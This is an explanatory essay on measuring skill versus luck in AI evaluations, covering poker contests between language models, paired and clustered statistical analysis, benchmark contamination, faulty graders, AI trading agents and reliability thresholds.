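Early contests between language models were too short to support a detailed ranking. PokerBattle, held online in 2025, had nine models and about 3,800 hands. The evaluation in PokerBench, a set of 11,000 poker decisions with known solutions, included fewer than 2,000 hands of actual play.

These counts come from *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a much larger contest on Google's competition platform Kaggle. Ten models available in February 2026 took part, and every pair played 10,000 deals from both sides, for a total of 20,000 hands per pair and 180,000 per model.

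The contest consisted of episodes of 100 hands. Within an episode, each model could read the record of earlier hands, including the opponent's cards, and adapt its play, so hands in the same episode are not independent. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers used a block bootstrap, repeatedly drawing whole episodes at random from the results and measuring how much the average varied between draws.

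GPT-5.2 won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% interval of 40 to 54. o3 came second with 30 (22 to 38), so first place is secure. GPT-5 mini was just as clearly last, losing 95 (87 to 103). The order in between is less certain. The researchers put Grok 4 (27) in a higher tier than Claude Opus 4.5 (18), but luck could easily explain that gap of 9, which has a standard error of about 7 if the two errors are independent. Even if the gap of 5 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is real, confirming it would take nearly four times as many hands. The researchers suggest giving more hands to closely matched pairs in future and fewer to lopsided ones.

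Dividing the number of hands by some factor widens the intervals by the square root of that factor, so a contest of 3,800 hands would have intervals about seven times as wide. GPT-5.2's margin of error would grow from 7 to about 48 big blinds, which is as large as its winnings. This is only a rough guide to PokerBattle, which had a different format, but it shows that a few thousand hands can identify a very weak player and not much more.

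In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) got more informative results from fewer hands. Each model played 5,000 hands against a very strong poker program built by their company, GTO Wizard, which also sells poker training. AIVAT corrected the results for luck, and the table gives some of them in big blinds per 100 hands.

| Player | Chips won | After AIVAT | Standard error |
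|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| A program that always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |

By chip count alone, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat a program that is probably far better than they are. The correction turns both wins into clear losses. A swing as large as 47 big blinds is plausible over so few hands. If the noise were the same as in DeepStack's match, the standard error of the chip count over 5,000 hands would be up to about 37.

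Even after the correction, 5,000 hands are too few to tell the top three models apart. GPT-5.3 is 4.3 big blinds ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, and the standard error of that difference is 5.3. GPT-5.3's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is 14.8 big blinds, or almost four standard errors, so that part of the ranking is reliable. *PokerSkill* (2026) used the same opponent and correction to test whether written advice on expert play helps language models. The advice reduced their losses by 49% to 61%. Effects of that size are much easier to detect than the gaps between leading models.

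Grok 4 came third of ten in *Game Arena*, but against GTO Wizard's program it did no better than a player who folds every hand. The choice of opponents probably explains much of the difference, though the two contests also used different prompts and stack sizes. In *Game Arena*, Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It placed third by beating weak players heavily, winning 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Playing more hands would make both results more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

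### Comparing two models item by item

An ordinary AI test can use the logic of a mirrored deal by giving both models the same items. A hard item then lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

To see how much, let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which models A and B score above their own averages on an item. The difference between the models then lies *a* − *b* above its average, and

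(*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*.

Averaging each term over the items gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items, and the more they do so, the less the difference varies. Suppose two models answer 400 items with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 240 | 40 |
| A wrong | 16 | 104 |

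A scores 70% and B scores 64%. Their variances are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.23. The covariance is the share of items that both get right minus the product of their scores, or 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.64 = 0.152. The variance of the difference is therefore 0.44 − 0.304, or about 0.136.

| Analysis | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the pairing | 0.440 | 3.3 points | −0.5 to 12.5 |
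| Item by item | 0.136 | 1.8 points | 2.4 to 9.6 |

Both rows use the same answers, but only the second gives good evidence that A is better on items like these. An evaluator who gave the models separate sets of items would need more than three times as many items to get the same precision. Miller recommends the item-by-item analysis for this reason and used it for the invented models Galleon and Dreadnought.

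AIVAT's correction for the cards uses the same formula, with the estimated luck in place of B's score. Kim and Sandholm show that subtracting the best multiple of such an estimate leaves a fraction 1 − *r*² of the variance, where *r* is the correlation between the estimate and the result. Removing 90% of the variance this way requires a correlation of about 0.95.

Pairing removes the variation that the two models share, but not the run noise, which is independent for each model. Suppose run noise contributes 0.04 to the variance of each model's score in the example. That is less than a fifth of the variance of A's score, but the noise from both models adds up to 0.08, which is 59% of the variance of the difference. Running each model five times would cut the 0.08 to 0.016 and the standard error of A's lead from 1.8 points to 1.3. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparing two models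 than for estimating one model's score on a wider pool of questions.

### Items that come in groups

The example treats the 400 items as independent, which they would not be if they came from 40 reading passages with ten questions each. Miller's other main recommendation, clustered standard errors, accounts for this. The evaluator adds up the deviations from the average within each passage before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction increase the standard error.

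For groups of equal size *m*, the effect is easy to calculate. If each item has variance *v* and any two items in a group have correlation *r*, the variance of the group's total is

*mv* + *m*(*m* − 1)*rv* = *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The first term is the variance for independent items, so grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.2 between the differences, the factor is 2.8. The standard error of A's lead rises from 1.8 points to 3.1, and the interval becomes −0.1 to 12.1. The lead is now in doubt because the interval includes zero.

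Items belong in the same group when they share something, such as a passage, a piece of software or, in *Game Arena*, an episode of 100 hands. Adding questions about the same 40 passages would help little, because the factor grows with *m*.

Later evaluators have combined Miller's methods with repeated runs. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, tested a five-agent system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. They ran it and a simpler system three times each on the same 100 questions. The five-agent system's answers scored 0.226 points higher for completeness on a scale from 0 to 2 (95% interval 0.115 to 0.344).

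Its lead in correctness was only 0.060 (−0.080 to 0.200), and this became a deficit of 0.010 when the grader saw only the final answers. When a different language model wrote the answers, the deficit was 0.118. A paired analysis with a single grader and a single model would not have shown this variation.

### When the items favour one model

Pairing cancels an item's difficulty only to the extent that the difficulty affects both models equally. If a test contains many questions that model A saw during training, the measured difference includes A's advantage on them. The item-by-item analysis will then show a misleading lead with a narrow interval. Clustered standard errors won't reveal the problem either, because their calculation is based on the assumption that the groups of questions are a fair sample of what the evaluator cares about.

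Provost and colleagues describe a similar limitation in their own benchmark. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random. More games against that opponent won't reveal the weakness, but anyone who noticed the habit could win every time. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit predictable play in this way. The researchers think the language models are predictable enough for a more flexible opponent to exploit heavily.

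The choice of game also affects the ranking. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also ran a chess contest, in which each pair of models played 40 games and switched colours halfway. Gemini 3 Pro came first, narrowly ahead of Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2 was fourth. GPT-5.2 won easily at poker, while Gemini 3 Pro came eighth of ten and lost 15 big blinds per 100 hands.

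## Applying the Dominant Factor Test to AI evaluation results

In *Morrow v. State*, the Alaska Supreme Court set four requirements for a contest in which skill predominates. They can apply to an AI test, with the model as the contestant, the items as the contest and the score as the prize. Most are sensible rules for designing a test, but one would exclude the most informative tests of the best models.

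### Morrow's requirements, one at a time

Contestants must have a real chance to use skill and enough information to form an educated judgment. In an AI test, a good enough model must be able to solve every item with the instructions, tools and time it gets. Many AI tests don't meet this standard. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. Some of these tasks have automated tests that reject working programs.

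The court also said that winning without skill must be impossible. An evaluator can check this by running an agent that has no skill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a "null agent", which only repeated each instruction, exposed real defects in a large benchmark. Passing an item is not evidence of ability if such an agent can also pass it.

The second requirement is that the general class of contestants must have the skill, not just a few of them. Applied literally, this would make a test of research mathematics a game of chance, because most models could only guess. But evaluators need such tests. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are strong evidence of ability partly because hardly any person or model could have produced them. The Alaska judges wanted to protect the public from contests that ordinary people could not win, a concern that doesn't apply to models.

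Skill must also control the final result, not just one stage of the contest. In an AI test, the last stage is the grading. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 failures on five tests in which agents operate websites or computer programs. The auditors judged 15.3% of the failing scores to be wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In one case, the grader failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. Other tasks had become impossible because a search engine had closed or a website required proof that the visitor was human. The requirement that skill control the final result is useful as a check on graders. The court's stricter remark, that chance must not influence even a lesser part of the problem, would disqualify every test of a model that samples its output.

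Finally, contestants must know the standard, and the organiser must apply it objectively. One Terminal-Bench 4.0 task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Its hidden tests check the range of each voice, but the instructions give no ranges. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), the model Kimi K3.1 Pro listed all four ranges anyway when asked to repeat its instructions. A model that knows only the instructions needs luck to satisfy such a rule, while one that has picked up the hidden tests has an advantage unrelated to its skill at harmony. In a fair test, the organiser therefore publishes the marking standard but keeps the answers secret.

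Scores can depend on the grader even when the grading is objective. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), language-model graders from two families ranked the agents in the same order, but one gave scores about 11.5 points higher. Their agreement on the order is enough to pick the best agent, but the gap between their scores is too large to support a claim that a model completes 80% of its tasks.

### The weight of chance changes with the players

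These requirements can rule out a bad test, but a good test still has to measure a particular model. Courts classify the game without considering the skill of the individual player, which works only if the balance of skill and chance is roughly the same for everyone who plays.

Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, used 200 different seeds to fix the shuffles and dice rolls in each of 15 tabletop games. Under each game seed, two or more equally skilled AI players played 1,000 games, with new seeds for their own random choices every time. If the shuffle had no effect, the first player would win about equally often under every game seed. Across the middle 95% of game seeds, the first player's win rate varied by 6 percentage points in Connect 4, which has no shuffle, by 27 in the card game Dominion and by 99 in poker. The poker result is extreme partly because players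 started with only five big blinds, and many games therefore lasted a single hand.

The researchers then gave the programs more thinking time, and the effect of the shuffle grew in nearly all the games. A strong player can take advantage of a good hand that a random player would waste. In the board game Catan, the board layout and dice made no measurable difference between random players, but between trained players, the first player won from 4% to 56% of games, depending on the seed.

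These results mean that chance can have more influence on a game as its players improve, even if the rules stay the same. A court deciding whether Catan is a game of skill or chance would therefore need to specify how skilled the players are. The results don't mean that a beginner has a good chance against an expert, because the opponents were always equally skilled.

### Six models and one skill share

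Statistical measures of skill depend even more on the players, because they measure differences within a comparison group. Suppose five models have true scores of 94%, 94.5%, 95%, 95.5% and 96% on a large pool of questions. Each model answers its own random set of 500 questions once.

The average true score is 95%. The models differ from it by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 points, so the variance between them is

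(1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1)/5 = 0.5 squared points.

A model with a true score of *s*% has a noise variance of *s*(100 − *s*)/500. This is 1.13 for the weakest model and 0.77 for the strongest, with an average of 0.95. The skill share, which is the variance between models divided by the total variance, is therefore

0.5/(0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 34.5%.

By the Dominant Factor Test, chance dominates. Yet every model answers at least 94% of the questions correctly.

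Now a sixth model with a true score of 60% takes the test. The group's average falls to 89.2%, the variance between models jumps to 170.6 squared points, and the average noise rises only to 1.6. The skill share becomes 99%, although the first five models and their scores have not changed.

| True scores of the models | Variance between models | Average noise | Skill share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94, 94.5, 95, 95.5, 96 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 34.5% |
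| The same five, plus 60 | 170.6 | 1.6 | 99% |
| 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 34.5% |
| 95, 95, 95, 95, 95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |

The five models in the third row fail almost everything. They have exactly the same skill share as the five that solve almost everything, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. A regulator therefore could not use the 34.5% to find out what a model can do.

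Other measures have the same weakness. Heeb's poker formula gives skill shares from about 27% to 85% for the original five models, depending on which two the evaluator compares. The variance measure also rises with the length of the test, reaching 50% with 949 questions instead of 500, and 84% with 5,000.

The skill share is useful for predicting how much of a lead will last. If one of the five models scores 97%, it is 2 points above the group's average of 95%. On average, only about 34.5% of that lead carries over to a new set of questions, so the best prediction for the model's next score is about 95.7%. This calculation works equally well whether the skill share is above or below 50%.

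### Whether random sampling counts as luck

Under gambling law, the chance that counts usually comes from outside the player, as with dice, cards or football matches played by others, but a language model's random choices happen inside the system that the evaluator is testing.

In *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, Cloud and Laber (2020) measure luck by counting only chance that comes from outside the players. They treat the deck as an extra player and calculate how much the average result changes with the order of the cards. Using 150,000 hands played against the poker program DeepStack, they estimated that card order accounts for only 0% to 2% of the variance in most people's profit from a hand.

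Cloud and Laber warn against concluding from this that poker is almost pure skill. Rock-paper-scissors uses no dice or cards, so a measure that counts only outside chance would show no luck in it, even though the winner is random when both players choose at random. Such a measure also leaves out luck that depends on how cards and decisions combine, such as a strong hand that is worth a lot only if the opponent bets. AIVAT's correction for the cards, which accounts for earlier betting, removed about a third of the variance in another large set of poker hands. Cloud and Laber conclude that a chance share above 50% would be enough to call a game one of chance, but a lower share would not prove that it is a game of skill.

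*Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games* (2024) counts the uncertainty created by a player's choice of strategy as skill. This makes sense in poker, where a player who deliberately varies their bluffs is harder to exploit. But a model taking a mathematics test has no opponent who could exploit it, so varying its answers helps only when it gets several attempts and needs just one success.

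Evaluators have good reason to treat sampling as part of the model, because training shapes the probabilities from which the software draws each token, and users receive the sampled answers. On this view, if a model has a 70% chance of solving an item, its ability on that item is 70%, and luck affects only whether a particular attempt succeeds.

The opposing view is that seeds and temperature are the evaluator's choices. An evaluator who fixed both, and controlled the hardware well enough, would get the same answer every time. On this view, the variation between runs comes from the test setup and isn't part of the model, just as the dice aren't part of a backgammon player.

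This objection holds for temperature but not for seeds. Temperature changes the success probabilities, which is why DeepSWE-preview's average score fell at temperature 0. An evaluator should therefore treat the temperature as part of the system, use the setting that users will have and report it. Fixing the seed only hides the luck, because a different seed would have given different answers and users won't have the evaluator's seed. The evaluator should average results over seeds instead.

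In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead set the temperature to zero for five repeated runs, so that any remaining variation would come from sources such as rounding and server load. They acknowledge that this may overstate reliability if users need a higher temperature to get the best accuracy. They could not change the setting for reasoning models, so they left those at the provider's default. Their comparisons of consistency between reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore compare runs with different amounts of sampling randomness.

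### Success that repeats without the skill

Heeb used persistence to answer the objection that poker winners were merely lucky. The same argument works for AI tests, since luck does not explain why a model keeps scoring 90% on new runs. But a model can also repeat a success because it has memorised the answers or because the grader keeps making the same mistake.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured memorisation in four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question and the complete reference answer, neither of which was in its input.

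By this strict rule, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the 164 programming tasks in HumanEval. In one, it copied the misspelling "examble". The model scored 100% on the test, but 3.66% when the researchers gave no credit for leaked items. Across 20 tests, the same adjustment cut its average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last of the four models.

The 3.66% corresponds to six tasks out of 164, the only six that had not leaked, so the model solved every task for which it could still get credit. It might have solved many of the leaked tasks honestly as well, so 3.66% is not an estimate of its programming ability. The original 100% is nearly useless as evidence in either direction. Changing the tasks is more informative because the model can still earn credit on them. The researchers also tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 89 programming tasks and on versions with altered requirements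 or starting code, and its success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a weak grader. SWE-bench Verified relies on tests that software developers wrote to check their own repairs, and a wrong repair can sometimes pass them. In one task, a program had to convert a database password to text before passing it on. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 repairs without the conversion passed.

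Yu and colleagues used language models to write extra tests for code that the original tests had missed, and to invent plausible wrong repairs that the new tests should catch. They rechecked 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests, all produced by the 30 leading agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. Some of the new tests may be too strict, since the method starts from a single reference solution. The researchers did include a step to remove tests that reject valid alternatives.

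An agent that resubmitted the faulty password repair would pass the original tests again. New items might not expose the problem either, because Yu and colleagues found weak tests about as often in SWE-Bench Pro. To find it, evaluators have to examine the grader itself.

### Skill and luck in AI trading

Stock trading combines all these problems, and researchers have begun to explicitly measure skill and luck in AI traders. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models through three periods of the US stock market, 91 runs in total. Two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the 2026 period, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run of each could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

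Wang then separated each return into two parts. One came from holding stocks that rose or fell with the market or with a common style, such as growth companies. The remainder, called alpha, could reflect skill in choosing stocks. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant. This is weak evidence against skill in any single run, because alpha measured over a year has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

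Stock picks have no obvious chance baseline, unlike answers on a multiple-choice test. Wang built one by replacing each stock an agent traded with a random stock from the same sector on the same day, and repeating this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should beat half of these random versions on average, and the real agents beat 54% of them. Seven runs landed in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, while luck alone would put four or five in each. An evaluator could use the same method for any agent whose choices can be swapped for random ones.

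Wang also found that memory could be mistaken for skill. Without any market data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed how stocks had moved during parts of 2022. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for dates after its training data ended. A model could use such memories to make money on every run of a simulation of 2022.

*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI traders. Market and style exposure explained most of their returns. One model's stock selection added roughly nothing, and the others' stock selection lost money.

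### What to keep from the courtroom

Despite the weaknesses of the Dominant Factor Test, three practices from the poker cases are worth keeping in AI evaluation, with some changes. Heeb tested his predictions on new hands, Weinstein tied the evidence to a session at a local club, and *Morrow* stated who had to prove what.

Predicting results on fresh trials is the most valuable test, but the evaluator has to decide what should be fresh. Rerunning the same items shows whether a score depended on luck in sampling the model's answers. New items show whether it depended on which items were chosen and, if the model has never seen them, on memorised answers. A new grader is needed to catch the old grader's mistakes. In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), researchers deliberately included a trading program that could see future prices. It easily passed a statistical correction designed to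 remove lucky strategies, because its results came from seeing those prices rather than from luck.

Stating the unit of play in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing the length of the test after seeing the results. The unit should match how people will use the system. For a theorem prover, it might be 100 attempts with one success needed. For a refund agent, it might be a month of refunds, all of which must be right. Weinstein's choice of a session at the club follows the same logic. The evaluator should not keep lengthening the unit until skill dominates, because any game with even a little skill in it will eventually pass.

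The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company requires an agent to succeed at least 95% of the time, and it succeeds in 97 of 100 trials. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 91.5% to 99.4%. Because that range includes 95%, the trials can't prove either that the agent meets the requirement or that it falls short. The company would therefore approve the agent if a safety team had to prove that it falls short, but reject it if the developer had to prove that it meets the requirement.

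*Morrow* put the burden of proof on the state because a defendant could go to prison. For an agent that could harm its users, the developer should bear that burden, since the developer chose to release the agent and can most easily run more trials. *What survives honest evaluation?* applied a rule of this kind to trading strategies written by language models. Some strategies made money on new data, but none did well enough to rule out luck, given how many the models had tried. Withholding approval was reasonable, though it doesn't prove that the profits were luck.

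### Fifty percent and other thresholds

A 50% threshold could apply to the skill share or to the success rate. Mustahsan and colleagues come close to applying it to the skill share when they classify AI results by their intraclass correlation. They use a scale from medical research on which a value below 0.50 means poor reliability and 0.75 or more means good reliability. On this scale, GPT-5 has poor reliability on the FRAMES questions, although it was the most accurate model on them. A model with a 99% chance of solving every item would have an intraclass correlation of zero, because no item is harder for it than any other.

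A 50% success rate is no better as a general standard. The table uses invented results to compare this standard with the chance baseline and with the reliability needed for the system's intended use.

| Result | Chance baseline | 50% line | Required reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% on 1,000 four-option questions | 25%, clearly exceeded | Not met | 95% for a reference tool, not met |
| 50% on 1,000 true-or-false questions | 50%, not exceeded | Just met | 95% for a reference tool, not met |
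| 3 computer-checked proofs in 100 attempts | Almost 0%, clearly exceeded | Not met | One valid proof, met |
| 97% of refunds correct | Almost 0%, clearly exceeded | Met | 99.9%, not met |

The first result is 3.7 standard errors above guessing, so it is good evidence of some knowledge despite being far below 50%. The second reaches 50% but gives no evidence of knowledge. For the refund agent, 50% is irrelevant because no company would accept errors in half of its refunds.

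Whether each answer has more than a 50% chance of being right matters when a system takes a majority vote over repeated answers to a yes-or-no question. If each answer is independent and has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 101 answers will be right about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Voting therefore helps on questions above the 50% threshold and hurts on questions below it, but the threshold is unrelated to whether skill or chance dominates.

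Recent proposals for measuring agents set reliability requirements instead. Rabanser and colleagues use twelve measures in four groups: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and how much harm its failures do. They tested 15 models on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of model releases, even though accuracy rose considerably. Agents handled technical faults well but often did worse when the request was reworded.

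Their measure of consistent outcomes has a familiar form. For an item that the agent solves with probability *p*, consistency is

(2*p* − 1)².

This is the square of Heeb's skill share, with the item success probability in place of the better player's chance of winning. It is zero when *p* is 50% and one when the agent always succeeds or always fails. It exceeds 0.5 only when *p* is above about 85% or below about 15%. Because an agent that always fails gets the maximum score, the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones is less impressive than it sounds. The estimate is also too high on average when there are few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score zero, but estimates from five runs average 0.2.

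Researchers disagree about whether to combine such measures. Rabanser and colleagues average three of the groups into one score but leave out harm, because an average could hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all the measures separate and recommends setting a minimum acceptable result for each before the runs begin. This is safer because a high score on one measure can't make up for a dangerous score on another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds measures of whether an agent can recover from its mistakes and whether people can keep control of it. Its measure of how often every repeated attempt succeeds also requires the agent to leave its records correct and cause no side effects.

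The minimum should depend on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews what it does but unacceptable if it acts alone. For comparison, they cite an industrial safety standard that requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need about 300,000 consecutive trials without a dangerous failure to support a claim that an agent meets this standard.
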